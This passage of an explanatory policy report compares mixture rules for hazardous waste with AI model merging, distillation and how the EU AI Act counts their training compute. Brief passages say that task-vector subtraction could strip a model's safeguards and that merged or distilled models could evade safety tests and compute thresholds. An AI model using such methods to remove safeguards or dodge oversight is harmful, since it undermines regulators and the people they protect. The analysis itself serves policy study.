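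EPA nearly lost the mixture and derived-from rules over procedure. Neither rule was in the hazardous-waste regulations it proposed in 1978, but both were in the final version in 1980. Shell Oil and other firms challenged them. In *Shell Oil v. EPA*, in December 1991, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down both rules because the public had not had a proper chance to comment on them. The court didn't decide whether the rules were a good idea, and it suggested that EPA could bring them back temporarily to avoid a sudden gap in regulation.

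EPA did so in March 1992, with an expiry date of April 1993. Later in 1992, Congress removed the expiry date and told the agency to revise the rules. The revision took nine years, mostly because there was no agreement on how a waste should stop being classified as hazardous. EPA's *Hazardous Waste Identification Rule (HWIR)* (2001) kept both rules, and the same appeals court upheld them in 2003.

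Companies and trade associations mainly objected that the rules covered many wastes that did not meet the law's own definition of hazardous, according to EPA's summary of the comments. One commenter called the derived-from rule a "legal fiction", and others said EPA had never weighed that rule's costs and benefits. The main objection was reasonable for trace amounts. Read literally, the mixture rule would make a million litres of harmless liquid waste hazardous if a single litre of listed solvent got into it.

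EPA has dealt with the clearest cases through exemptions:

- **Wastewater.** Small amounts of certain solvents may enter a wastewater system that water-pollution law already covers. The limit is 1 part per million for a group that includes benzene and carbon tetrachloride, and 25 parts per million for a group of other solvents. In its basic form, the calculation divides the solvent a plant uses in a week by its weekly flow of wastewater.
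- **Wastes listed for a property they can lose.** If EPA listed a waste only because it was ignitable, corrosive or reactive, a mixture that no longer has any of those properties is not hazardous. The ban on dilution can still apply to it.
- **Very small producers.** The mixture rule does not apply to them. They may combine hazardous and ordinary waste, even if the mixture exceeds their monthly quantity limit, as long as it shows no hazardous characteristic, according to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher.
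- **Delisting.** A facility can petition EPA to exclude its particular waste, but it has to supply the evidence.

In 1995 EPA proposed a more general rule, under which any listed waste would automatically leave the hazardous waste system if it fell below set concentrations, but it never made the rule final. States can be stricter than the federal government (EPA, 2022), so a mixture that is exempt federally may still be hazardous under state law.

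### What each design costs

The tax, the Shell contract and the waste rules each classify a mixture differently. The IRS relied on a definition by name. Shell's first clause used a percentage cut-off. The waste rules attach a status to the material, which it keeps through mixing and processing. IRS lawyers also split the ethanol fuel into its parts, which is possible with a tax because money divides easily. For a mixture of 100 barrels, the amount that each rule covers depends on how much of it is restricted material:

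| Restricted barrels in 100 | Covered by a 50% cut-off | Covered by a status that follows the material | Covered by splitting the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 49 | 0 | 100 | 49 |
| 51 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

A definition by name has no column because the quantities don't determine the answer. A statute that names the mixture covers all 100 barrels. If the statute names only an ingredient, someone has to decide whether that ingredient is still there after mixing, and the argument over condensate in dilbit shows how uncertain that can be.

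A definition by name is easy to apply, since an inspector needs no laboratory and no history of the cargo, but it causes problems when the industry changes and the wording doesn't. Importers gained an exemption from the oil-spill tax without blending anything, because oil from tar sands had seemed exotic in 1980, and more than a decade of bills has not removed it. Vague names can also widen an exemption, as the Bakken argument shows. The 2025 bill would name mixtures and derived oils explicitly and let an agency add more. That seems sensible, because it would make a definition by name work more like a status that follows the material.

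Under a percentage cut-off, traders can calculate how much dilution they need to evade the rule. To bring the restricted share of a mixture down to *c*, they need (1 − *c*)/*c* barrels of other material for each restricted barrel. That is one barrel at 50%, nine at 10% and 99 at 1%. A low cut-off therefore makes dilution much more expensive, but it can still be worthwhile, and traders have a reason to stop just below the cut-off wherever it is set. Above the cut-off, the rule also excludes material that isn't itself restricted. Under Shell's first clause, a cargo that was 51% Russian would have been entirely unacceptable, including the non-Russian diesel.

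Under a status rule, a factory that mixes one tonne of listed sludge into 99 tonnes of ordinary sludge ends up with 100 tonnes of regulated waste, so it has good reason to keep the two apart. That is an advantage over a cut-off, which rewards mixing. The drawback is that status rules also cover harmless material. Exemptions reduce this problem, and several of them set concentration limits, such as the 1 and 25 parts per million for wastewater. But EPA sets those limits, whereas Shell wrote its own number into its contract. The EPA limits are also far below 50%, and the plant has to show that it qualifies.

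Classifying a mixture by its origin also depends on records. A laboratory can measure the viscosity of a blend in minutes, but it would struggle to show how much of a tank of diesel came from Russia. The refiner in the IRS case used inventory software to account separately for crude and oil-sands liquids that had travelled through the same pipeline, and a factory usually knows which process its sludge came from. Traders who mix diesel at sea may have no such records, or false ones, so a rule against any Russian content could be enforced mainly against honest sellers.

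## Merging the weights of two models

Of the three ways to combine AI models, weight merging is the most like blending oil, because everything in the new model comes from its parents' weights. But merging sometimes produces a model much worse than either parent, even when the parents are closely related.

### Averages and task vectors

A plain average counts both parents equally. A weighted average can favour one of them:

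θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' weights, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the first parent's share.

Many newer methods work with the changes that fine-tuning made to a model, not with its full weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract the weights of the base model from those of a model fine-tuned from it, and call the difference a task vector:

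τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

To merge two models with the same base, they add the two task vectors, scale the sum and add it back to the base:

θ_new = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)

They choose λ by trying several values on set-aside examples. The formula gives the plain average of the two fine-tuned models when λ = ½ and applies both sets of changes in full when λ = 1.

Suppose a model has only three weights, and two developers fine-tune it, one for maths and one for code:

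| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Maths model | 1.6 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Code model | 1.0 | 2.8 | −1.6 |
| Maths task vector | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Code task vector | 0 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Merge with λ = ½ | 1.3 | 2.45 | −1.1 |
| Merge with λ = 1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | −1.2 |
| TIES merge | 1.6 | 2.8 | −1.6 |

With λ = ½, the merge keeps only half of the maths model's change to weight 1, even though the code model left that weight unchanged. At weight 3 the two models' changes point in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so the merged weight ends up close to the base model's and the merged model loses what both had learned there.

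TIES-Merging, the method in the last row, tries to reduce this interference. It first trims each task vector, usually keeping only the largest 20% of its changes, because Yadav, Tam and colleagues found in *TIES-Merging* (2023) that the rest hardly affect performance. In the example, this removes the maths model's change of +0.1. For each weight, the method then adds up the remaining changes in each direction and picks the direction with the larger total. At weight 3, that is downwards, by 0.6 to 0.4. Finally, it averages only the changes in that direction. Weight 3 therefore keeps only the code model's change, and any maths skill that depended on that weight is lost.

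How much accuracy a merge loses depends on which models are merged and how many. When Ilharco and colleagues merged pairs of specialized image classifiers, the merged models kept an average of 98.9% of the originals' accuracy. Their best merge of all eight classifiers kept 91.2%. Yadav and colleagues lost more with T5-large, a language model. Its fine-tuned versions scored an average of 88.8, each on its own task. Simply averaging their weights produced a model that scored 59.6. Task arithmetic scored 73.5, and TIES scored 74.4, or 76.9 with tuned settings.

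Task vectors can also remove a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model's general language ability barely changed. Someone with a model's weights could try the same method to remove its safeguards.

### Which models can merge

Merging requires the weights of every model involved, so the vetted organisation in the opening example couldn't merge Mythos with Kimi. It receives only Mythos's outputs, and would have to train Kimi on those instead.

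The parents also need the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and sizes of layers, so that each weight in one model has a counterpart in the other. A shared base model helps because the units inside a neural network can swap places, along with their connections, without affecting its output. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep its order of units, but two models trained from scratch generally end up with different orders. Researchers have developed ways to match the units of separately trained networks before averaging them, but nearly all merging of language models relies on a shared base.

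Someone who stole Mythos's weights probably could not merge them with Kimi's, because two companies trained the models separately and their architectures are unlikely to match. A doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), rates the merging of specialist models as highly relevant to open-source models and less relevant to large, single frontier models. An open base model may have thousands of fine-tuned versions that can be merged with one another, but a restricted model that a company trained from scratch has no related models outside that company.

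### The leaked Mistral model

A restricted model can share an origin with open models if its developer built it from an open one. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b, a model with 70 billion weights, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked model was an old one that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. In most early tests by users, it did at least as well as Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

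Many hobbyist models of the time were also descendants of Llama 2, so there were many models Miqu could be merged with. One hobbyist merged it with Midnight Rose, a model for storytelling and role-play, using SLERP, a kind of weighted average that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The merge kept Miqu's first and last layers unchanged and raised Midnight Rose's share to half in the middle ones. The hobbyist thought the merged model kept much of Midnight Rose's character and gained Miqu's ability to handle long texts, but had tested it only on storytelling and role-play, according to Hugging Face's *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0*. That page lists 12 further merges made from it. A second version, described in Hugging Face's *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5*, merged the first with another model, Tess-70B, and passed some of its maker's tests that the first had failed.

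The hobbyist warned users that every model derived from Miqu was "only suitable for personal use", because it contained leaked weights. The mixture rule for hazardous waste similarly passes the status of one ingredient to everything made from it. But anyone could still download the merge. Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to take the original leak down, and only suggested that the poster "might consider attribution". So the episode shows that people will merge leaked weights, but not what would happen if the developer objected.

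Anyone who had downloaded the leaked Miqu model already had all its abilities, so merging wasn't needed to get them. The merges added a different writing style and more copies, none of which matched the original file, so a website that searched only for exact copies would miss them. When a model's weights are public but its licence restricts their use, the licence may forbid merging, but nothing technical prevents it, and the developer would likewise have to notice the merge to enforce the licence.

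### Sakana AI's search for a recipe

The best-known case of a merged model outperforming all the models it was made from comes from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. They merged one model that was good at Japanese with two that were good at maths in English. All three were fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

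Their merging method combined TIES with DARE, which drops a random part of each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate. The recipe had just six settings. For each parent, one controlled how strongly its changes counted and the other how many of them to keep. To choose the settings, the researchers used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tries a batch of settings, sees which do best and draws the next batch from around those. It tried 1,000 recipes and scored each on 1,069 maths problems translated into Japanese. The researchers then tested the best recipe on 250 other problems:

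| Model | Score on Japanese maths (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, the shared base | 2.0 |
| Shisa Gamma 7B, the Japanese parent | 9.6 |
| WizardMath 7B, a maths parent | 18.4 |
| Abel 7B, a maths parent | 30.0 |
| TIES merge with standard settings | 4.4 |
| DARE-TIES merge with standard settings | 35.2 |
| Merge with evolved settings | 52.0 |
| Evolved merge with extra layers from the Japanese parent | 55.2 |
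| GPT-3.5, for comparison | 50.4 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 78.8 |

The result depended heavily on the settings. With standard settings, a TIES merge of the same three parents did worse than any of them. Fine-tuning a single parent on the 1,069 problems brought it to 43.2 at best, less than the merge scored. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two parents of 13 billion weights, which scored 13.2 and 8.0, the merge scored 31.2.

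The last merge in the table, with 10 billion weights, also used a method that stacks whole layers from different models. Stacking doesn't strictly require a common ancestor, but it is fragile. With standard settings, a stacked model scored zero, and Akiba and colleagues found that even their tuned version, which rescales the data passing between layers, fails if one parent was fine-tuned for much longer.

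The search took roughly 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. This estimate assumes that each answer was about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) long and that running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. The merge needed so little compute because it reused training that other people had already done, and that training took far more. Developers had trained the Japanese parent on an extra 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that comes to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly a thousand times as much as the search.

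### When a merge beats its parents

Sakana chose parents with complementary skills and searched for the best recipe for one task. Merging models more or less at random gives much smaller gains. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four open base models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 12 fine-tuned versions of each that other people had published. They merged random selections and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks.

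Merging two models with task arithmetic beat the base model 49% of the time, and the average change was about zero. Merging all 12 versions beat the base in every family, but only by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. TIES produced even smaller gains, and two more elaborate methods made the models worse.

Hitit and colleagues also report that merges of four or more models usually beat the best single parent in three of the four families. This result is hard to trust because nine of the 12 versions of one base model score higher in the same table than the version treated as the best. The fourth family, Llama 3.1 8B, is more informative. One of its fine-tuned versions was unusually strong, and no merge of four or more models beat it. A merge of a strong restricted model with weaker open ones would probably also fail to beat the restricted model.

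Larger models seem to merge more easily. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made 10,866 merges from base models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned each base into nine specialists, in subjects such as algebra, chemistry and code, and measured how well merges of different numbers of specialists predicted unseen text. The average error, or loss, closely followed a simple formula:

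L = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

Here N is the size of the base model and k is the number of specialists in the merge. L∞(N) is the loss the merge would approach with unlimited specialists, A(N) sets how much adding specialists can reduce the loss, and b is a small constant. L∞ falls as the base model grows. With all nine specialists, the average loss was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for one with 32 billion weights. Five or six specialists were enough for about 90% of the gain, and the merges came close to a single model trained on all the subjects together.

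These specialists were easy to merge because Wang and colleagues had trained them in the same way from the same base. Merging models from different projects can produce a much worse model. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, averaged the task vectors of two specialists that Alibaba had built on its Qwen2.5 7B model. On a test of school maths, the maths specialist scored 84.4%, the code specialist 81.8% and the merge 22.0%. Of the 22 merges they studied, 15 performed close to the base model or better and seven collapsed, with none in between.

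Lee and colleagues trace most of these collapses to disagreement between the parents, which they measure by the variance of the task vectors at each weight. In the three-weight example, the variance is 0.25 at weight 3, where the two models pull in opposite directions, and 0.09 at weight 1, where only one of them moved. From the average variance *I*, they calculate a score before merging:

score = c√(I/K)

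where K is the number of parents and *c* is the scaling of the merged changes. Five of the seven collapsed merges were above a certain threshold on this score, and none of the 15 harmless ones were. The researchers then used the score to predict the outcome of 14 merges before testing them, and got 12 right.

Longer training moves models' weights further apart. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on Japanese text and another on medical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them still did no harm. After up to another billion at a higher learning rate, each copy was better in its own field, but their merge scored 20.3 points below the original model. This suggests that a powerful restricted model would be hard to merge even if its developer had started from an open one, because the developer would have trained it so heavily.

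The researchers also propose a fix, called PRISM, which shrinks the merged changes where the parent models disagree. It prevented the Qwen merge from collapsing, but mostly by keeping it close to the base model. In total, its changes were about 2% as large as those from plain averaging. The fixed merge lost much of the specialists' skill, scoring 30.2% on a harder maths test, compared with 53.6% for the maths specialist and 41.4% for the code specialist.

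### Combined skills and new ones

Merged models generally perform somewhere between their parents, according to *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025). That seems to conflict with Sakana's result, but both can be true if a task requires two skills at once. Suppose that, to solve a problem, a model must first understand the Japanese and then do the maths. With invented numbers:

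| Model | Understands the question | Does the maths | Solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Maths parent | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Merge | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The merge is worse than the better parent at each step, but it solves more than twice as many problems as either parent. Sakana's real results fit this pattern. WizardMath scored 83.2% on similar problems in English, so it could do the maths. The researchers also counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was in Japanese, which penalised a maths model that solved a problem but explained it in English.

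*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a finance model and a maths model both failed a question about a company's accounts. The finance model misread one of the figures, and the maths model did an irrelevant calculation. The merged model found both figures and did the right calculation. The paper calls this an emergent capability, but also explains it as a combination of the finance model's reading and the maths model's reasoning. This is one hand-picked example, and the paper also includes failures.

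A much stronger claim would be that merging can create an ability that isn't just a combination of what the parents could already do. Zhou and Rodolà tested this in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026), using abilities and behaviours that appear during fine-tuning although nobody trained for them directly. Their model trained on two tasks together was good at auditing other models, but no weighted merge of two models trained on one task each matched it.

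Zhou and Rodolà also merged models that had become broadly misaligned as a side effect of fine-tuning. If both parents were misaligned, the merge kept most of the misalignment. If only one parent had an emergent trait like this, merging diluted it, usually faster than it diluted the skill that parent had been trained for. If dangerous abilities behave the same way, merging a restricted model with a harmless one would be a poor way to pass them on.

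The greater risk from merging may therefore come from two models that are each harmless. If a dangerous task needs two skills and each model has only one, both could pass a test that the merged model would fail, so a regulator who tested only the original two would miss the danger.

### Do cheap merges defeat compute thresholds?

In the spring of 2024, the American policy writer Dean Ball used Sakana's experiment to argue against compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional. Merging needs very little compute because it reuses models that are already trained, and thousands of open models are available. If merging could reliably produce stronger models, developers could get them without a training run large enough to reach a threshold. Ball acknowledged that nobody yet knew how well Sakana's method would generalise.

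Merging was only one part of Ball's case. Banks generally want to grow, so a rule that applies above a certain size works against their interests only at the margin. But AI developers already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball also thought that regulators would face a bad choice as models became more efficient. If they raised the threshold to keep up with the largest models, smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities without being covered. If they left it unchanged, it would eventually cover much of the industry. Ball would stop using compute to decide which models to regulate, though governments could still require developers to report the largest training runs. He would otherwise rely on existing law, voluntary standards and better safety testing.

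The usual reply is that a compute threshold only needs to identify which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from autumn 2024, answers critics of thresholds this way but doesn't discuss merging. It proposes that regulators require tests for dangerous capabilities on every model above the threshold, but restrict a model only if the results justify it. It argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models, whose developers can afford the tests. Testing every new model would heavily burden startups, and most of the tests would find nothing.

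Merging makes it even more necessary to have some kind of filter for deciding which models get a full set of safety tests, because no regulator could test them all. Wang and colleagues made more than 10,000 merged models for a single paper, and Sakana's search went through 1,000 candidates to find one good one.

But a filter based on compute would miss a merge like Sakana's, which had only 7 billion weights but scored 52.0% on Japanese maths, compared with 18.0% for Llama 2 70B, a general model ten times its size. If that skill had been dangerous, a threshold set high enough to catch only the largest models would not have led anyone to test the merge. Transformer accepts that a compute filter can miss dangerous models, and suggests also covering any model whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the threshold. That would include a dangerous merge in principle, but someone would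 still have to suspect and test it.

So far, the evidence suggests that Ball was right about narrow skills but that merging poses little threat to thresholds for general capability. Gains of around one percentage point on general benchmarks won't turn a group of small models into a frontier model. Better training methods are a more serious problem for thresholds, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 showed. Merging matters more when the parent models are above the threshold, because the merged model starts with their capabilities and adds almost no compute. It counts as a large model only if the law includes the compute used to train its parents.

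## How the EU AI Act counts merged and distilled models

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act of 2024, counts the compute behind every model that goes into a merge, but not the compute that trained the teacher of a distilled model. Both rules are in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

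The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, and they appear to be current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says the Commission issued guidelines on the subject on 28 April 2026, but everything the law firm describes is already in the 2025 text. The later date may come from an update to the Commission's website. The download page there, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the July 2025 date.

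### The presumption of systemic risk

The relevant part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, the Commission includes any model that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model's provider is usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation requirements.

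A smaller class of models has "systemic risk" under the Act. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The exemption for open-source models does not cover models in this class.

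The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects an estimate before pre-training begins. A provider whose estimate is under the threshold still has to track the model's total compute throughout its life, including any that a later merge adds.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing, for example with benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, so Anthropic could not take Claude Fable 5.2 out of the class by pointing to the safeguards that distinguish it from Mythos 5.2.

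### Capable models below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria that include benchmark results and how widely people use the model. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months.

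This power could cover a merged or distilled model that performs far better than its compute suggests. However, the standard for comparison rises as the best models improve, and the European Commission says it isn't a fixed level of capability. In 2028, a student model that could do what Mythos could do in 2026 might be just as useful to an attacker as Mythos was, but it might be too far behind the best models to qualify.

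The Commission would also have to find out about the model. Strictly, any model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the class, whatever its compute. But a high test score doesn't oblige a provider to notify anyone. For now, notification is required only under the 10^25 threshold and a separate rule for people who modify a model already in the class. The Commission could add benchmarks through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law it can adopt without putting the AI Act through the full legislative process again.

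### What goes into the total

The preamble to the Act says that cumulative compute covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The Commission infers a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It then applies the rule to particular cases:

| Compute used for | Does it count? |
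|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model itself | Yes |
| Training the models that went into a merge | Yes |
| Training an existing model whose weights were the starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
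| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has written. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

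The Commission's guidelines clearly state that providers need not include compute used to train the parent models in distillation, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Lawyers have nonetheless disagreed about distillation. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) takes the rule to mean that the original model's compute must count.

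The confusion may come from student models that start from an existing model's weights, because the compute used to train those weights does count. If an organisation trained a copy of Kimi on Mythos's answers, as in the opening example, the total would include Kimi's training compute but not Mythos's.

Leaving out the teacher's training compute is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule, because that training contributes a lot to what the student can do. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that, to close loopholes, developers should count all the compute they use to develop a model. That would presumably include the compute for a teacher that a company trained only to distil it, but not for a teacher that belonged to another company.

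But counting every teacher in full would have absurd results. If someone fine-tuned a tiny model on a hundred answers from GPT-4, it would take on all of GPT-4's training compute and count as a systemic risk, much as the litre of solvent makes a million litres of waste hazardous. Counting only part of the teacher's compute would avoid this, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, found no reliable way to convert a student's improvement into a share of its teachers' training compute.

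Erben and colleagues also recommended not counting the generation of any synthetic data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledged that the Act's preamble favors counting it. The Commission's distinction between public and private data looks like a compromise.

### Two parents just under the threshold

Suppose a company has trained one model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another with 4 × 10^24, so that both are under the threshold. If it merges them, the total is

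9 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^24 = 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

and the merged model is over. The company has to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties unless it can rebut the presumption.

It might well succeed, because a merged model is often no better than its stronger parent. Erben and colleagues warn that adding up the parents' compute overstates what a merged model can do. They also worry that the threshold could discourage merging, a useful technique that some leading developers routinely use to combine branches of a model trained in parallel. A rule that counted only the larger parent's compute would avoid both problems, but developers could then split a large training run into smaller ones and merge the results.

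The calculation is also inexact, because the Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore estimate exactly 10^25 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.3 × 10^25, and its model would not count as over the threshold.

A company that trained both parent models has its own records, but someone who merges two downloaded models depends on what the developers have published. If they have published little, the estimate could easily be off by more than 30%, as Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were.

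### A shared base

Models that merge well usually share a base. The merge of two fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5 72B in the earlier example is over the threshold if the base's training compute counts twice. If it counts once, and each developer spent 10^23 FLOP on fine-tuning, the total is 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The Commission tells providers to include the compute that trained the combined weights, but it doesn't mention the case where those weights come from the same base model. Erben and colleagues would count the base model's compute once, then add the compute used separately for each version.

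Counting shared training once is almost certainly the better reading, because counting it repeatedly would give absurd totals when a developer averages several saved copies from a single training run, which is common practice. Ten copies from near the end of a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would add up to almost 5 × 10^25, about ten times what the developer used. The Commission says it considered advice from the pool of experts that produced the study, so it would probably count the base once too.

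A technical standard could settle the point, but the Commission had not requested any standards on general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

If the base counts once, merging fine-tuned versions of one model will rarely cross the threshold. It would take 27 versions that each add 1% to Qwen's compute. Under the same rule, if the two larger parents share a base that took *S* FLOP to train, their merge totals 1.3 × 10^25 − *S*, which is over the threshold only if *S* is less than 3 × 10^24.

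Erben and colleagues are more lenient about mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few at a time. If a developer built one from ten existing models, each trained separately with 10^25 FLOP, the researchers would count only the largest model's compute, giving 10^25. The Commission's rule on existing weights seems to require counting all ten, which gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could use their approach to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they had seen no sign of anyone doing this.

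### A small student of a large teacher

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. At about six operations per weight per token, the training takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The data includes 10 billion tokens of private training examples from a teacher model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The teacher uses 100 billion of its weights to generate each token.

Generating text takes about two operations per active weight for each token, so the teacher's work adds

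2 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

to the student's total. That is less than a thousandth of what the student's own training took, and the total stays at about 3 × 10^24, well under the threshold. If the teacher's training counted, the total would be 1.03 × 10^26, more than ten times the threshold.

Using the teacher more heavily makes little difference:

| What the teacher writes | Compute to generate it (FLOP) | Student's total (FLOP) |
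|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 2 × 10^21 | 3.002 × 10^24 |
| 100 billion tokens, of which the developer keeps the best 10 billion | 2 × 10^22 | 3.02 × 10^24 |
| All 10 trillion tokens of the training data | 2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 35 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps the best 10 trillion | 7 × 10^24 | 10^25 |

Even in the last row, the student reaches the threshold but does not exceed it. The largest training set among the Commission's worked examples has 36 trillion tokens, so a teacher would have to generate about that many before its output determined whether the student crossed the threshold. A developer could also remove this part of the total by publishing the data, but would rarely need to.

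The position may be different for a company that distils its own model, because the European Commission treats anything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as further development of the same model. The Commission mentions distillation and merging as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a company distilled its 10^26 FLOP model into a smaller version, the Commission could regard the two as one model with the same duties. That argument is weaker if the student had a large pre-training run of its own, as this one did, and it doesn't apply to an outside developer who buys the teacher's answers.

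### The one-third rule

Many people who merge or distil models start from one that somebody else made. The Act doesn't say when such a person, whom the Commission calls a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the altered model. The Commission considers the modifier a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

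Modifiers who meet this criterion must document only their own changes if the original was an ordinary general-purpose model. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties.

The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. People modifying large models would have reached a fixed figure with less data than people modifying small ones.

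If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier who knows that figure can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 before meeting the criterion, but one who can't work it out can use only a tenth as much.

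Distillation into an existing model usually takes far less compute than the one-third threshold. If Kimi used 100 billion weights for each token, training it on 10 billion tokens of Mythos's answers would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of the lowest substitute figure, so the organisation in the opening example would not meet the criterion.

Merging uses almost no compute. A weighted average of two models with 70 billion weights takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, which is more than 100 billion times less than the lowest threshold. Sakana's entire search for a merging recipe also used thousands of times less than that threshold, yet the merged model did far better on Japanese maths than any of the models that went into it. The Commission expected people to modify models mainly by training them on more data. Compute is a reasonable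 guide to how much that training changes a model, but not to how much merging does.

The criterion could cover some merges if the compute that trained the second parent counts as compute used for the modification. Adding the 4 × 10^24 model to the 9 × 10^24 model would then be a modification of 44%, which is over a third. The Commission includes that compute in the merged model's total, which supports this reading. But the second parent's developer did not train it for the merge, and the guidelines are written for a single original model, without an explanation of which parent that would be.

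On the narrower reading, the counting rules and the one-third rule can leave a gap. If an outsider downloads the two parents and publishes a merge, the merged model is over the threshold at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the outsider isn't its provider under the one-third criterion, and neither original developer made it. Ordinary fine-tuning can lead to the same result. Someone who uses 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train the larger parent further brings the total to 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, while adding just under a third of that parent's original compute.

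The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat someone who merges models as the provider of the result if the merge significantly changed what the model could do, however little compute it took. The Commission would need to test the merged model against its parents. Another study in the same collection as Erben and colleagues' proposes a framework for classifying modified models by changes in their behaviour, which would suit merging much better. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the one-third criterion at present and says it may change its approach.

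The Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for them. The Commission gives uploading a model to a public repository as an example of putting it on the market, but a hobbyist who merges models and shares the results might argue that there was no commercial activity.

### The review of the threshold

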